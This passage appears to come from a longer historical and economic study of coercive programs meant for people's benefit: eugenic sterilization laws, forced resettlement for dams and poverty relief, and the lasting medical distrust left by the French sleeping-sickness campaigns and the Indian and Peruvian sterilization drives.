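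*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces how Fisher's 17% figure was received. Britain's Eugenics Society, which was campaigning to legalize voluntary sterilization, distributed thousands of copies of his article. Its president asked him for a longer pamphlet, preferably "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, who had spent years with patients and their families, called the figure an absurdity. He said that only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient had parents who were also certified. Under the single-gene theory, about 19% should have had at least one affected parent if affected people had as many children as everyone else, so some part of the theory did not fit the patients.

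By the end of 1930, the society had dropped the number, its main statistic, from its pamphlets, but it kept its policy. Parliament rejected its bill the next year by 167 votes to 89. The society then began arguing that poor people deserved the same access to sterilization as rich people, who could pay for it privately.

### Objections already in print

The arithmetic assumed that one gene caused the trait, which favored the case for eugenics. Most traits that worried eugenicists had many causes, some of them social. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) collects the published criticisms, which began early.

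In 1913 David Heron, a London statistician who strongly supported eugenics, attacked the American research as careless, biased and self-contradictory. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the researchers assumed that both were carriers, then searched the family's history for relatives who might fit the label. Some of this history was gossip. One fieldworker described a man who had been dead for almost fifty years as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" because that was how a few old neighbours remembered him. Davenport's family trees seemed to show that pellagra was hereditary, but it comes from a lack of the vitamin niacin, and families eat the same food. In 1919 he explained the love of the sea in naval officers' families as a recessive trait.

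The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed traits were hereditary instead of testing whether they were. In 1924 the zoologist H. S. Jennings wrote that the idea of one gene for each characteristic was dead, and that the same genes can produce very different results in different conditions. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan added in 1925 that nobody could trace the inheritance of feeblemindedness without first deciding where it began and ended. He thought social reform would probably work faster. Virginia still won its case in 1927, and Japan passed its law 31 years after Punnett's article.

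But an objection in a journal may never reach a legislator. Allen finds that scientists published little criticism before 1925 and often kept their doubts private. In 1915 Morgan resigned from the American Breeders' Association's committee on animal breeding because he thought it was claiming more than the science could justify, but he gave this reason only in a letter to Davenport. In 1934 the rabbit breeder E. C. Richardson, a member of Britain's Genetical Society, wanted the society to answer Nazi claims about Jewish "blood". He proposed letting its committee comment on heredity in the press, but the members voted this down, ten to five. The justices who decided Carrie Buck's case had Laughlin's opinion and no expert evidence against it.

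This lack of public criticism helps to excuse the early lawmakers, but it is a weaker excuse for the governments that passed laws in the 1930s and 1940s, when critics were publishing much more. In 1936 a committee of American neurologists published a book-length review of eugenic sterilization, in which they concluded that much of the mental illness research used to support it was invalid.

### Why the programs outlasted the criticism

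Many people supported sterilization for reasons that did not depend on the genetics being right. Paul cites considerable evidence that they hardly cared whether heredity or upbringing caused feeblemindedness. They thought that people labeled feebleminded made bad parents and cost too much to keep in institutions. Sterilization looked like a way to release these people safely, and it became more attractive during the Depression of the 1930s, when governments were short of money. In 1952 Japan extended its law to people whose mental illness or disability was not hereditary, so the lawmakers must have had reasons besides genetics.

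Even people who understood the genetics could accept sterilization's slow progress. Jennings, who did much to explain the arithmetic to the public, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain". Repeating the objection won't change the mind of someone who has already allowed for it.

Institutions had their own reasons to carry on. A superintendent who could sterilize people and send them home had more free beds and lower costs. Davenport and Laughlin ran the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre on Long Island that depended on the theory being true, and neither changed his mind. The psychologists Henry Goddard and Carl Brigham also had reputations at stake, but they publicly withdrew their claims about inherited intelligence. Allen thinks the criticism may have most affected the people who paid for the research. The Carnegie Institution asked outside scientists to inspect the Eugenics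 Record Office, received scathing reports, and stopped funding it at the end of 1939, but the state sterilization laws did not depend on that money.

The diagnosis was also hard to disprove. "Feebleminded" had no agreed test, so poverty, a pregnancy outside marriage or a relative in an institution could all serve as evidence. If an inmate did badly after leaving, officials could take that as confirmation, and if she did well, they could say that sterilization had made her release possible. An inquiry into India's sterilization quotas could count errors such as operations on unmarried men, but when the same doctor defined feeblemindedness and diagnosed it, there was no independent standard for identifying a misdiagnosis.

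The people sterilized were the most likely to notice a wrong diagnosis, but they had the least chance to report it. They were often young, poor or shut in an institution, and a court or guardian could speak for them. The diagnosis itself gave officials a reason to discount what they said. Some did not know what the surgeon had done, and others kept quiet out of shame. Because each of them faced the problem alone, they did not become a group that politicians had to answer to. Officials heard mostly from each other, so the program could seem to be going smoothly for decades.

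A legal deadline in Japan protected the government when victims stayed silent. They generally had 20 years to claim damages, so a girl sterilized in 1970 lost her right to sue in 1990, while the law that had authorized the operation was still in force.

Britain had much the same science as the United States but never passed a sterilization law. Labour members cast 130 of the 167 votes against the 1931 sterilization bill, and some opponents doubted that people with learning disabilities could really consent. Britain did let officials indefinitely confine people labelled feebleminded, under an act of 1913. Still, the comparison suggests that whether a country passed a sterilization law depended more on its politics than on its geneticists.

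Some people in Britain asked to be sterilized. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries in the Eugenics Society's files from 1930 to 1936, nine of them from disabled people who did not want to pass on a condition. One man with deformed hands and feet had five unaffected children, then a sixth with nearly the same deformity. He was sterilized in 1931, and members of the society paid for the operation. Others wrote because they wanted reliable birth control or because another pregnancy would endanger the wife's health. A voluntary clinic could have helped many of them, and its staff would have learned which conditions people themselves wanted to avoid passing on.

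### What ended them

Revulsion at the Nazis damaged the reputation of eugenics but did not end the programs. Aylward and colleagues report that sterilization continued in the United States and Canada after 1945. Paul describes a revival of eugenics among prominent scientists in the 1950s and 1960s, when Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and others called for some control over who had children. By the mid-1970s eugenics was in disrepute.

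Paul attributes this mainly to the civil rights, patients' rights and women's movements, and to scandals over medical experiments, which led people to distrust doctors who claimed to know best. She warns that her evidence comes largely from a few famous scientists. In the 1970s bioethicists, who valued patients' autonomy, replaced scientists as the main public voices on genetics, so public opinion may have changed less than the published record suggests. But the dates she gives fit the changes in the law better than the dates of the genetic discoveries do. Sweden, for example, began to require consent in 1976.

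Apologies and payments took much longer. Sweden agreed to compensate victims in 1999, after newspaper articles had revived the subject. In 2013 North Carolina became the first American state to do so. The US Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

In Japan, disability campaigners helped get the eugenic clauses repealed in 1996, but the government maintained for years that the operations had been legal at the time. A woman who had been sterilized as a teenager sued in 2018, and others followed. A 2019 law offered victims ¥3.2 million each. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the old law had been unconstitutional and that the state could not use the 20-year limit on claims to avoid liability. Parliament then apologized and raised the payment to ¥15 million for each person sterilized, with ¥5 million for spouses.

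Compensation has reached few of the victims. *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the government had received 2,847 claims by the end of September 2026 and approved 2,061. Only 933 of the approvals were for the full payment to a living person who had been sterilized, less than 4% of the estimated 25,000 victims. Many of the others have died. Records are often missing, so the review panel accepts testimony that is plausible and not clearly unreasonable. If the government had applied this generous standard in 1970, it could have paid many more victims while they were alive, and it might also have stopped the sterilizations sooner.

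### Would better genetics have prevented it?

Defenders of science can fairly reply that the movement grew on bad genetics. Davenport's promise to remove feeblemindedness in one generation was false, and a legislature that knew this in 1907 might have been less interested in sterilization. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen argues that growing knowledge of heredity did much to discredit eugenics in the 1940s and 1950s. New ideas can take decades to spread, so the early date of Punnett's article does not show that better genetics made no difference.

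Better knowledge sometimes did help. The physician Lionel Penrose surveyed patients at an institution in Colchester and showed in 1938 that mental disability had many different causes, both inherited and environmental. He later used Fisher's own statistical methods to argue that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any effect of selection. He also studied phenylketonuria, a recessive condition that damages the brain. In the 1950s doctors found that a special diet begun in infancy prevents most of the damage, so a planner who knew about the diet would have much less reason to stop carriers from having children.

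Other discoveries helped eugenicists. *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* (1948) accepts that many genes influence intelligence and physique, and concludes that these traits matter more for practical eugenics than rare single-gene diseases do. Paul says that in the 1920s most people took the arithmetic of hidden carriers as a reason to extend eugenics to the carriers. By the 1970s the same arithmetic seemed to prove that eugenics was futile, because people had come to value individual rights more highly.

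If officials in 1924 had been able to test everyone's genes, they could have eliminated the trait in one generation, apart from new mutations, by sterilizing carriers as well as affected people. In the example where 1 person in 100 is affected, another 18 are carriers, so this policy would have worked much better than sterilizing only affected people but would have sterilized 19 times as many. Extending it to every serious recessive condition would have been absurd, since Penrose (1946) thought that about two people in three probably carried at least one. Officials would have had to decide which conditions were bad enough to include, and they could not have decided that from gene tests alone.

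Better genetics in 1907 might have prevented some of the early American operations. It is much less likely to have stopped the later ones, since every operation under the Swedish and Japanese laws came more than 17 years after Punnett's article. Many of those operations would not have happened if the patients had known what the surgeon planned and had been free to refuse, even if the doctors had still believed everything Davenport told them.

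## Forced resettlement: what compensation leaves out, and when movers gain

Governments that move people off their land usually pay them for it, but many people moved for dams, roads and slum clearance ended up poorer even after being paid. If the payment had covered everything else they lost, they would have been worse off only in losing the right to refuse. In India, development projects displaced close to 20 million people over about four decades, and as many as 75% of them never recovered their old living standards, according to *Eight Main Risks* (Cernea, 1996).

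Most of the moves studied by Michael Cernea, the World Bank's first sociologist, were meant mainly to benefit other people, as when a dam supplies power to cities and water downstream. They are still useful evidence about benevolent overrides, because a family can lose its fields, neighbours and customers whatever the reason for the move. Tanzania's villagers, for example, lost the use of good land even though the government moved them for their own benefit.

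### What the valuer doesn't count

Cernea compared field studies from many countries and found eight ways displaced people become poor. Compensation based only on the value of land and houses does not account for most of them.

| Risk | What the valuer counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landlessness | The land, but often not what it produced | At Kenya's Kiambere dam, the average farm shrank from 13 hectares to 6 |
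| Joblessness | Nothing | 17% unemployment among people moved for the Yacyretá dam in Argentina and Paraguay, far above the general rate |
| Homelessness | The old house, often for less than a new one costs | About 20% of people moved for China's Danjiangkou reservoir became homeless and destitute |
| Marginalization (sliding down the economic ladder) | Nothing | Most people moved for Nepal's Kulekhani dam were worse off, partly because their new land was less productive |
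| Illness and death | Nothing | Schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, rose from 1.8% to 75% among adults living beside Ghana's Akosombo reservoir |
| Hunger | Nothing | 55% of families moved for Sri Lanka's Victoria dam were still on food stamps in 1986 |
| Loss of common property | Usually nothing | In dry parts of India, common land supplied at least 91% of poor households' firewood |
| Social disintegration | Nothing | After the move for India's Rengali dam, families put off weddings and villages gave up their harvest feasts |

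Even land and houses are easy to undervalue. At Kiambere, farms shrank by 54%, from 13 hectares to six, but family income fell by 82%. Maize yields per hectare also fell by 68%, so a family that planted the same share of its land with maize would have harvested only about 15% as much as before. Paying families for the seven lost hectares would not have made up for the poor soil on the six they now had.

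The social losses are even harder to price. Poor households lend each other money, share food and mind each other's children. In the Philippines, Cernea reports, such private transfers raised the incomes of the poorest fifth of households by more than 75%. People have no legal title to their neighbours' help, and if officials scatter the neighbours, it can take years to build the same trust with strangers.

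Market prices would be too low for many people even if the valuer made no mistakes. A market price is what some owners accepted for their land. A family that could have sold at that price but stayed presumably valued its farm more highly. And when a government pays a whole valley at once, the families compete for the same few farms nearby, which pushes up the price of a replacement.

### Gains on paper

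*An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (Cernea and Kanbur, 2002) partly explains why planners approve projects that leave so many people worse off. In it, the economist Ravi Kanbur describes how his profession struggled with projects that have losers, since a rule that nobody may lose would block nearly everything. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed approving a policy if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The winners don't actually have to pay, so a dam can pass this test even if the people it displaces go hungry.

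Most economists dislike that result, and many would give more weight to a poor person's losses. The World Bank put such weights into its operations manual in 1980. But according to the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees, whom Kanbur quotes, the weights were hardly ever used because staff were under pressure to lend, and an analyst who honestly reported against several projects would never have been promoted.

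Cernea goes further than Kanbur. He thinks even full compensation could not restore people's livelihoods, because it only replaces what they had before. He argues that resettled people also need new investment, funded partly from the project's own earnings. Kanbur would add a general safety net for people whom compensation misses.

Cernea hoped that his list of risks would become a self-destroying prophecy, because planners who knew the dangers could prevent them. This is the most hopeful version of the knowledge explanation, and it has some support. China adopted better resettlement policies after the disaster at Danjiangkou. A World Bank evaluation found that resettlement later succeeded even at remote Yantan, and credited a clear mandate to restore the settlers' incomes. But IIED's *Resettlement from large dams* reports that although international lenders have kept improving their safeguards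 since the 1990s, papers in scientific journals don't confirm that displaced people have done any better. Perhaps nobody has measured the improvement, but it would be odd for a large one to go unnoticed for so long.

### The Tonga and the Kariba dam

The best-studied case is the Kariba dam on the Zambezi, between what are now Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Central African Federation, a short-lived union that white settlers dominated, began the project in 1955 with the World Bank as its main lender. The lake displaced about 57,000 Gwembe Tonga, who farmed the valley.

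The dam's electricity was mainly for industry, above all the copper mines. *Resisting Modernisation?* (Tischler 2011) shows that officials nevertheless defended the dam as a means of African advancement. The Bank's experts wrote that industry would "hasten the transition of the Africans to a money economy". The Tonga were supposed to benefit eventually, after everyone else. British officials also wanted to placate the settlers and prevent a power shortage at the mines, so this is a borderline case of benevolence.

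In December 1954 the governor of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, warned that the evictions would cause serious hardship and possibly deaths. Officials in London also knew that the dam would use up money and labour that could have gone to African development in the north.

Hezekiah Habanyama, the chief councillor of the Tonga's local administration, decided that nobody could stop the dam and began to bargain. He and his colleagues drew up a list of conditions, the "24 Points", which the governor eventually signed. The most valuable condition let the northern Tonga return to the lakeshore once the reservoir had filled, to fish and to farm the fertile strip that the water uncovers each year. Officials on the southern bank permanently barred the Tonga there from the shore. Matanzima (2021) attributes much of the lasting poverty of Zimbabwe's Tonga to this exclusion. The northern Tonga did better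 partly because their negotiators knew what they needed and were able to insist on it.

Some villagers refused to go. In June 1958, a minister told the British parliament that people had protested violently when officials arrested a headman who would not cooperate with the move (Hansard 1958). Eight people died in a confrontation over the resettlement that September.

The anthropologists Elizabeth Colson and Thayer Scudder had begun studying the valley in 1956, before anyone moved. The Gwembe Tonga Research Project (2008) calls their work the longest continuous study of its kind in Africa. Scudder reported in *Manmade Lakes and Social Change* (1966) that the settlers needed about two years to clear enough land to feed themselves and depended on famine relief until then. He blamed poor scheduling, because governments paid little attention to resettlement until work on a dam had started and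 then had to rush people out before the water rose. The governments of Ghana and Egypt had promised to prepare better farmland in advance. But a year after some Ghanaian communities moved, the farming program was well under way in only one of 52 planned settlements, and Egypt had reclaimed less than a tenth of the promised acreage when its settlers arrived.

Earlier surveys would have helped, and Scudder asked for them. But the families also could not make the government keep to its timetable.

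In 1966 Scudder was fairly hopeful about Kariba because the new lake fishery had given many Tonga a much higher standard of living. On later visits, he and Colson found that conditions kept improving until about the mid-1970s, then declined for a long time as soils wore out, the war in Rhodesia reached the valley, and the price of Zambia's copper collapsed. They had no comparison group of similar people who had stayed by the river, so it is hard to say how much of the later poverty came from the move. The lack of electricity is a clear failure even without a comparison group. Kayawe (2013), in *Electricity for All but Those the Kariba Dam Displaced*, found that most of the relocated villages still had no power more than fifty years later.

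### Fifty large dams

Scudder later tried to find out how typical Kariba was. *The Future of Large Dams* (2005) reports a survey he carried out with John Gay of resettlement at 50 large dams around the world. They chose dams that had enough information available, rather than choosing at random. For each one, they used published research, project documents and Scudder's own fieldwork to judge whether living standards had risen, stayed about the same or fallen for most of the people who moved.

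Resettled people's living standards could be judged at 44 of the dams. They improved at 3 (7%), returned to their old level at 5 (11%) and got worse at 36 (82%).

The 82% failure rate could be too high or too low for large dams as a whole. Anthropologists are more likely to write about a resettlement that is going badly, but well-documented dams often have a foreign lender watching, so the dams that nobody studied may have been worse. Comparing families before and after resettlement probably makes the results look too good. If a country grew richer over twenty years while the displaced families only got back to where they started, the survey would count them as restored even though they had fallen behind.

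Chinese estimates cited by Cernea and Kanbur are less bleak, with about a third of the people moved for water projects resettled well, a third so-so and a third badly. *Rethinking resettlement* (Chen, 2006) puts the number of people displaced by dams since the 1950s at 22 million, with as many as eight million of them in absolute poverty.

Displaced families sometimes end up clearly better off materially. In 2017 researchers surveyed random samples of families who had moved about three decades earlier for India's Sardar Sarovar dam and of former neighbours who had lived just high enough up the hills to stay. The displaced families were far better off in televisions, phones and vehicles, and they lived closer to schools, hospitals and markets. Years of protest had won many of them farmland instead of cash. Even so, about half said they would rather go back to their old villages if they could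 have the same land again.

Scudder spent most of his career hoping that a well-run dam could do more good than harm, but by 2014, at 84, he had concluded that large dams were not worth their cost (Leslie, 2014).

### A volcano and a wrecking crew

Some people who had to move have benefited greatly. On 23 January 1973 a volcano erupted on Heimaey, an Icelandic fishing island of about 5,000 people, and nearly everyone left by boat that night. The eruption destroyed about a third of the houses. Their owners received cash compensation, while the other families still had homes to return to.

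In *The Gift of Moving* (2022), the economists Emi Nakamura, Jósef Sigurdsson and Jón Steinsson treated the path of the lava as random. About 42% of the people whose houses were destroyed left the island for good, compared with 27% of those whose houses survived. The two groups had been similar beforehand, so any later gap in their average earnings should come from the extra 15 people in every 100 who moved because of the lava. Dividing that gap by 0.15 gives the average gain for each of those movers.

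For people who were under 25 at the time, moving raised earnings by roughly $27,000 a year and added more than three years of schooling. Both estimates have wide margins of error, since so few people moved only because of the lava. The younger movers' parents ended up slightly worse off, if anything.

The result is more surprising because Heimaey was not a poor place. The researchers think the island suited people who were good at fishing but gave many others little use for their talents. A girl who would have made an excellent lawyer, for example, had little chance to find that out there.

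Eric Chyn found a smaller gain in Chicago. In the 1990s the city's housing authority demolished some of its worst public housing blocks and gave the tenants vouchers towards rent elsewhere. In *Moved to Opportunity* (2018), Chyn compared children from those blocks with children from nearby blocks that were left standing. The authority often chose buildings for reasons such as burst pipes, which had little to do with the families inside. As young adults, the displaced children were 9% more likely to have a job, earned 16% more, and had fewer arrests for violent crimes. Their parents' employment and earnings did not noticeably change. Earlier research on the same demolitions found that teenagers already in high school became more likely to drop out.

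These studies suggest that people don't always choose best for themselves, so we can't assume that a family is better off where it is just because it has stayed. Families on Heimaey could have moved to Reykjavik at any time before the eruption. In Chicago, the gains were larger than those in an earlier experiment that offered vouchers to families who had applied to move. Chyn suggests that the children of parents who would not have applied may have had the most to gain.

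But the people who gained from moving were mostly not the ones who had chosen to stay. A father with a boat and a crew on Heimaey had good reason to stay, but the cost fell on a daughter too young to decide. Mill's argument that people know their own interests best has little bearing on how well they judge their children's. The parents also could not have known what the researchers worked out forty years later. And earnings leave out much of what Cernea listed, including the loss of neighbours.

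Neither case was a program to improve people's lives by forcing them into a place planners had picked. Lava destroyed the homes in one case. In the other, Chicago officials forced people out mainly to get rid of failing buildings, and families with a voucher could rent from any landlord who would take it. Unlike the Tonga, who had to go where the government sent them, people in both places received money they could use to live elsewhere, so a parent who knew that a child needed a particular school, or a grandmother close by, could act on that.

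If families stay put because moving is expensive and confusing, a government can make it easier to move without forcing them. In a randomized trial in Seattle, Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and their colleagues helped some families with housing vouchers search for homes, deal with landlords and cover the deposit. Of the families who got this help, 53% moved to neighbourhoods where poor children tend to do well, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Most of the families who moved to such areas because of the help had apparently been willing to live there all along.

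### China's register of the poor

China's recent relocations are the largest attempt to move poor people for their own benefit, and the planners knew far more about each family than the planners at Kariba did. In 2014 the government sent about 800,000 people into the countryside to register poor households. They listed nearly 90 million people and recorded why each household was poor, such as illness, bad land or a lack of schooling. Between 2016 and 2020, the government moved about 9.6 million registered people out of remote mountains and other places where it thought they could not prosper, mostly into new housing near towns.

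The official figures can't show how much relocation raised incomes, because they have no comparison group. The average income of the people relocated rose from 4,221 yuan in 2016 to 9,313 yuan in 2019, and by the end of 2020 the government had declared all of them out of poverty. But rural incomes were rising across China, and registered households were getting other help too. Officials had also chosen these families because they were poor at the time, and some would have recovered from an illness or a bad harvest without moving. In addition, the careers of the local officials who reported the results depended on those results.

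Independent research supports part of the official account. In *Across a Few Prohibitive Miles* (2023), the economists Li Zhang, Lunyu Xie and Xinye Zheng found that relocation raised incomes as households moved from farming into wage work. The drawbacks are harder to see in income figures. A family that used to grow its own vegetables and burn its own wood has to buy food and fuel after moving to a flat, and an older farmer may find no work in town.

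The register does seem to have fixed one old problem by giving officials better knowledge, as the knowledge explanation predicts. In earlier relocations, families had to pay much of the cost of a new house, so the poorest often stayed behind while better-off neighbours took the subsidy. After 2016, officials had a list of who was poor, and the rules capped a registered household's payment at about 10,000 yuan. They also capped new homes at 25 square metres per person so that nobody would go into debt for a big one.

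The government calls these moves voluntary. Brooke Wilmsen and Mark Wang had already questioned that word in *Voluntary and Involuntary Resettlement in China: A False Dichotomy?* (2015), because a family's agreement means less when officials control all the alternatives. The later program generally required families to give up their old houses for demolition, so those who regretted moving had no house to return to.

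The most serious reports of pressure come from Tibet. Human Rights Watch, in *"Educate the Masses to Change Their Minds"* (2024), found that since 2016 officials had moved or begun moving 500 whole villages, with about 140,000 residents. The government justified many of these moves as good for the environment and the villagers. Human Rights Watch could not do interviews in Tibet, so it relied on government documents and more than 1,000 articles in China's official media. These sources describe officials repeatedly visiting reluctant families, sometimes telling them that they would lose services if they stayed. China's government denies that the moves were forced.

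The evidence of this pressure comes from official articles, whose writers wanted to show how patiently officials had won people over. They may have picked the most stubborn villages, so we can't tell from the articles how common the pressure was. But they had no obvious reason to invent opposition to a government policy. In one village in the Nagchu region, about 200 of the 262 households at first did not want to move to a site nearly 1,000 kilometres away, but every household eventually agreed to go.

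Planners can use household data to find families that need a ramp, a job or a cheaper flat, but officials can also use it to choose which family to persuade next. How they use it depends on what happens after a family refuses to move. In Nagchu, officials had data on local opinion that was nearly as good as a planner could want. It showed that three-quarters of households opposed the move, and the officials treated it as a list of people they still had to persuade.

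## How people respond to compulsion: distrust, resistance and experiments

Officials can often force people to accept a treatment or a move, but forcing them to cooperate afterwards is much harder. A surgeon can sterilize a man who doesn't want the operation, but a vaccination program needs parents to bring a baby to the clinic several times, and parents frightened by the government may stay away. So force can make a program fail even if the planners chose a good goal and had their facts right, and it can also damage later, unrelated programs.

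### The sleeping sickness campaigns

Sleeping sickness is a parasitic disease that tsetse flies spread. The form found in western and central Africa can last for months or years before it reaches the brain and kills. Early in the twentieth century it became epidemic across the region, probably because colonial rule had put many more people on the move. In some river districts of the French Congo, a fifth of the population had it, according to *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940* (Headrick, 2014).

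In 1917 Eugène Jamot, who ran the Pasteur Institute in Brazzaville, devised mobile medical teams that went from village to village. French colonial governments used such teams between 1921 and 1956 in Cameroon and in what are now Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. Jamot wanted to kill the parasites in the whole population so that healthy people would not catch them, so this was partly a case of preventing harm to others. Officials also worried about a shortage of labour, but they believed they were saving Africans from a terrible disease.

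Soldiers travelled with the doctors, and villagers had to be examined, often at gunpoint. The teams felt people's necks for swollen glands, tested their blood and sometimes drew spinal fluid. In Cameroon in 1928, they examined 663,971 people and diagnosed the disease in 17% of them.

The main early drug was atoxyl, which contains arsenic. The dose that cleared the parasites was close to the dose that poisoned the patient, and up to 20% of patients went partly or completely blind. In some areas the teams injected everyone, sick or not. Other colonial powers gave up atoxyl in the 1920s, but the French kept using it well into the 1930s. It cost about 7 francs per patient, while the safer tryparsamide cost 44. A badly given injection of tryparsamide could also cause an abscess immediately, whereas the blindness from atoxyl usually appeared after the team had left.

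The French therefore knew about the danger. They could ignore it because it fell on patients who had no say in which drug they got. Headrick describes a contrasting case in Kiziba, a kingdom on Lake Victoria under German rule. From 1907 a German doctor there paid young men from the king's circle to find people with swollen glands and bring them to a camp for atoxyl. Villagers fled the young men. Once people had decided that the drug did more harm than good, the king withdrew his support, and the doctor stopped employing the young men. People also fled into the bush from Jamot's teams and so missed the follow-up injections that the treatment required, but the teams kept visiting.

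Later the teams switched to Lomidine, a drug that doctors believed would prevent sleeping sickness. Everyone in a village had to be injected every six months. The injections were painful and made people dizzy, and some people developed gangrene or died. Doctors considered the drug too dangerous for Europeans. It also turned out not to prevent the disease. In 1974 a French doctor who had taken part in the campaigns called the injections "pointless, dangerous, and therefore pointlessly dangerous".

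Even so, Headrick judges that the French had overcome the epidemic by the late 1930s, and the population began to grow again after a long stagnation. Using force did not stop the campaigns from achieving their immediate aim, although nobody knows how well a voluntary campaign with the safer drug would have done.

### What the injections left behind

In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, the economists Lowes and Montero (2021) looked for effects on people's use of medicine two generations later. They used annual reports in French military archives to count the years in which the teams visited each area, then compared these counts with health surveys from 1994 to 2014.

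The surveys recorded how many of nine standard vaccinations each child under five had received. On average, children had received just over half. The share was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas that the teams had visited for fifteen years than in otherwise similar areas that they had never visited. The surveys also offered adults a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV. Only 4.8% of people refused, but fifteen years of visits were associated with an increase of 5.4 percentage points, roughly a doubling of the refusal rate.

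The teams may have gone more often to places that were already different. To deal with this, Lowes and Montero used an instrument, a factor that affected where the teams went but should not affect vaccination in any other way. They chose how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet. Women soak cassava in rivers to remove its cyanide, which exposes them to the flies. Cassava also yields more food per acre, so farmers clear less of the bush where the flies live. Areas better suited to cassava had more sleeping sickness and got more visits. Using only the differences in visits that soil predicts, the researchers estimate that fifteen years of visits lowers vaccination by 12.5 points and raises refusals by 8.2.

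But soil might matter for other reasons, such as its effect on diet or income. Cameroon allows a check on this, because Britain governed a strip of it and ran no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, areas with soil suited to cassava have fewer vaccinations and more refusals on the French side, but not on the British side.

The evidence on blood tests is stronger than the evidence on vaccination. When the researchers use the instrument, the vaccination estimate is significant only at the 10% level. If they also leave out people's present wealth and schooling, it shrinks to about 4 points and could easily be due to chance. Other results fit the same pattern, though. People in heavily visited areas are less likely to have been to a clinic in the past year, even though they live no farther from one. World Bank health projects also get worse ratings in these areas, but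 the Bank's other projects do not.

The distrust seems to be specific to medicine. People from heavily visited areas trust their neighbours, the courts, the police and the army as much as anyone else does.

Areas with more visits had more soldiers, but also more arsenic, dirty needles and Lomidine, and the study can't separate their effects. A family whose grandfather went blind has good reason to avoid injections, whether or not anyone forced him at gunpoint. If force had been the main cause, we might expect some of the distrust to extend to the police and the army. The colonial army left long ago, however, so the fact that it doesn't is only a hint that bad medicine mattered more.

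### Vaccination after India's sterilization drive

India's sterilization drive of 1976–77, in which officials used quotas, threats and sometimes the police, is closer to a test of how people respond to force itself, because a vasectomy usually works as intended. Still, a permanent operation that a man did not want seriously harms him even if the surgeon performs it perfectly, and some men died.

Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, studied what happened to childhood vaccination soon after the sterilization drive. They measured coercion by how far each state exceeded the sterilization target the central government had set for it. The average state performed about twice as many sterilizations as its target, and Haryana, next to Delhi, performed more than four times as many. Using a 1982 rural survey, they compared children born after the drive began with their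 older siblings and with older children in the same village.

Younger children's chance of having had any vaccine, relative to older children's, was 14 percentage points lower in a state that reached twice its target than in one that just met it. About 75% of children had had at least one vaccine. For the triple vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the equivalent difference was about 7 points, compared with an average of around 20%. The triple-vaccine result could be due to chance when siblings are compared, and it is only slightly more certain when children in the same village are compared.

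Pelras and Renk found no sign that states with more coercion had cut clinics or staff. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so they do not seem to have cared less about their babies' health. But the study covers only 16 states, and Pelras and Renk assumed that parents everywhere vaccinated children at the same age. If parents in high-coercion states merely waited longer, some of the younger children would have caught up later.

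Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, looked for an effect almost forty years later, among children in a 2015–16 survey. Sanjay Gandhi, who ran the drive from Delhi, had most influence over nearby states, so Sur used each state capital's distance from Delhi as an instrument. Sur estimates that an average amount of extra sterilization lowers the share of vaccinations that children complete by 8.1 percentage points, from an average of 32.1%. Distance from Delhi did not predict sterilizations in the year before the drive, or sterilizations of women during it, when men were the main targets.

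These checks show that distance tracks the drive fairly well, but it may also track other things, because northern India differs from the south in many ways that affect children's health. Using the same method, Sur finds that the drive raised child deaths by 2.7 percentage points, when the average was 4.5%. That rise seems large for an 8-point fall in vaccination, so the method is probably also picking up other differences between the states.

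India's sterilization drive of the 1970s could plausibly have made people distrust its vaccination program. The ministry that had run the sterilizations started the national vaccination program in 1978, and some of the health workers who had pushed people into the operation later had to persuade parents to vaccinate. During a polio outbreak in 2002, a rumour spread in northern India that the vaccine drops were a secret way of sterilizing children. The rumour was false, but many people still remembered the sterilization drive, so it was hard for the government to deny it convincingly.

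### Peru and the effect of finding out

Peru's government sterilized more than 260,000 women between 1996 and 2000, under President Alberto Fujimori. It said fewer births in poor areas would reduce poverty. Officials set monthly targets and took away health workers' right to object. Many women later reported that staff had lied to them, threatened to withhold benefits or never told them that the operation was permanent. Fujimori tightly controlled the press, so most Peruvians learned about this only after he fled the country in November 2000 and a new government began to investigate.

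Because the disclosure came late, researchers can study the effect of the news separately from the effect of the operations. *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (León-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán, 2022) uses an official register of women who say they were sterilized without proper consent. About a fifth of districts have at least one woman on the register, and the paper compares these districts with the rest before and after 2001.

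The program was meant to limit births, but after the news came out, contraceptive use in the affected districts fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to other districts, from an average of 55%. Parents also became 2.4 points less likely to take a sick child to a public clinic, which 17% did on average. Some went to private clinics instead, so the overall fall in treatment was small enough to be due to chance. People came to distrust the government, the civil service and the courts more, but not other institutions. Peruvians seem to have blamed the state more than medicine, unlike the people in Central Africa.

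Women who had been too young for the program reacted as strongly as older ones, so the news affected even people whom officials had never pressured. The reaction was concentrated in places that had voted heavily for Fujimori's party. León-Ciliotta and colleagues think his supporters felt let down.

The contraceptive result disappears when the researchers use victims per head of population instead of the total number, although the decline in children's health remains. León-Ciliotta and colleagues also cite research finding that the children of sterilized women got more schooling and were healthier. A full account would have to weigh these gains against the harm to the women and to everyone who later avoided a clinic.

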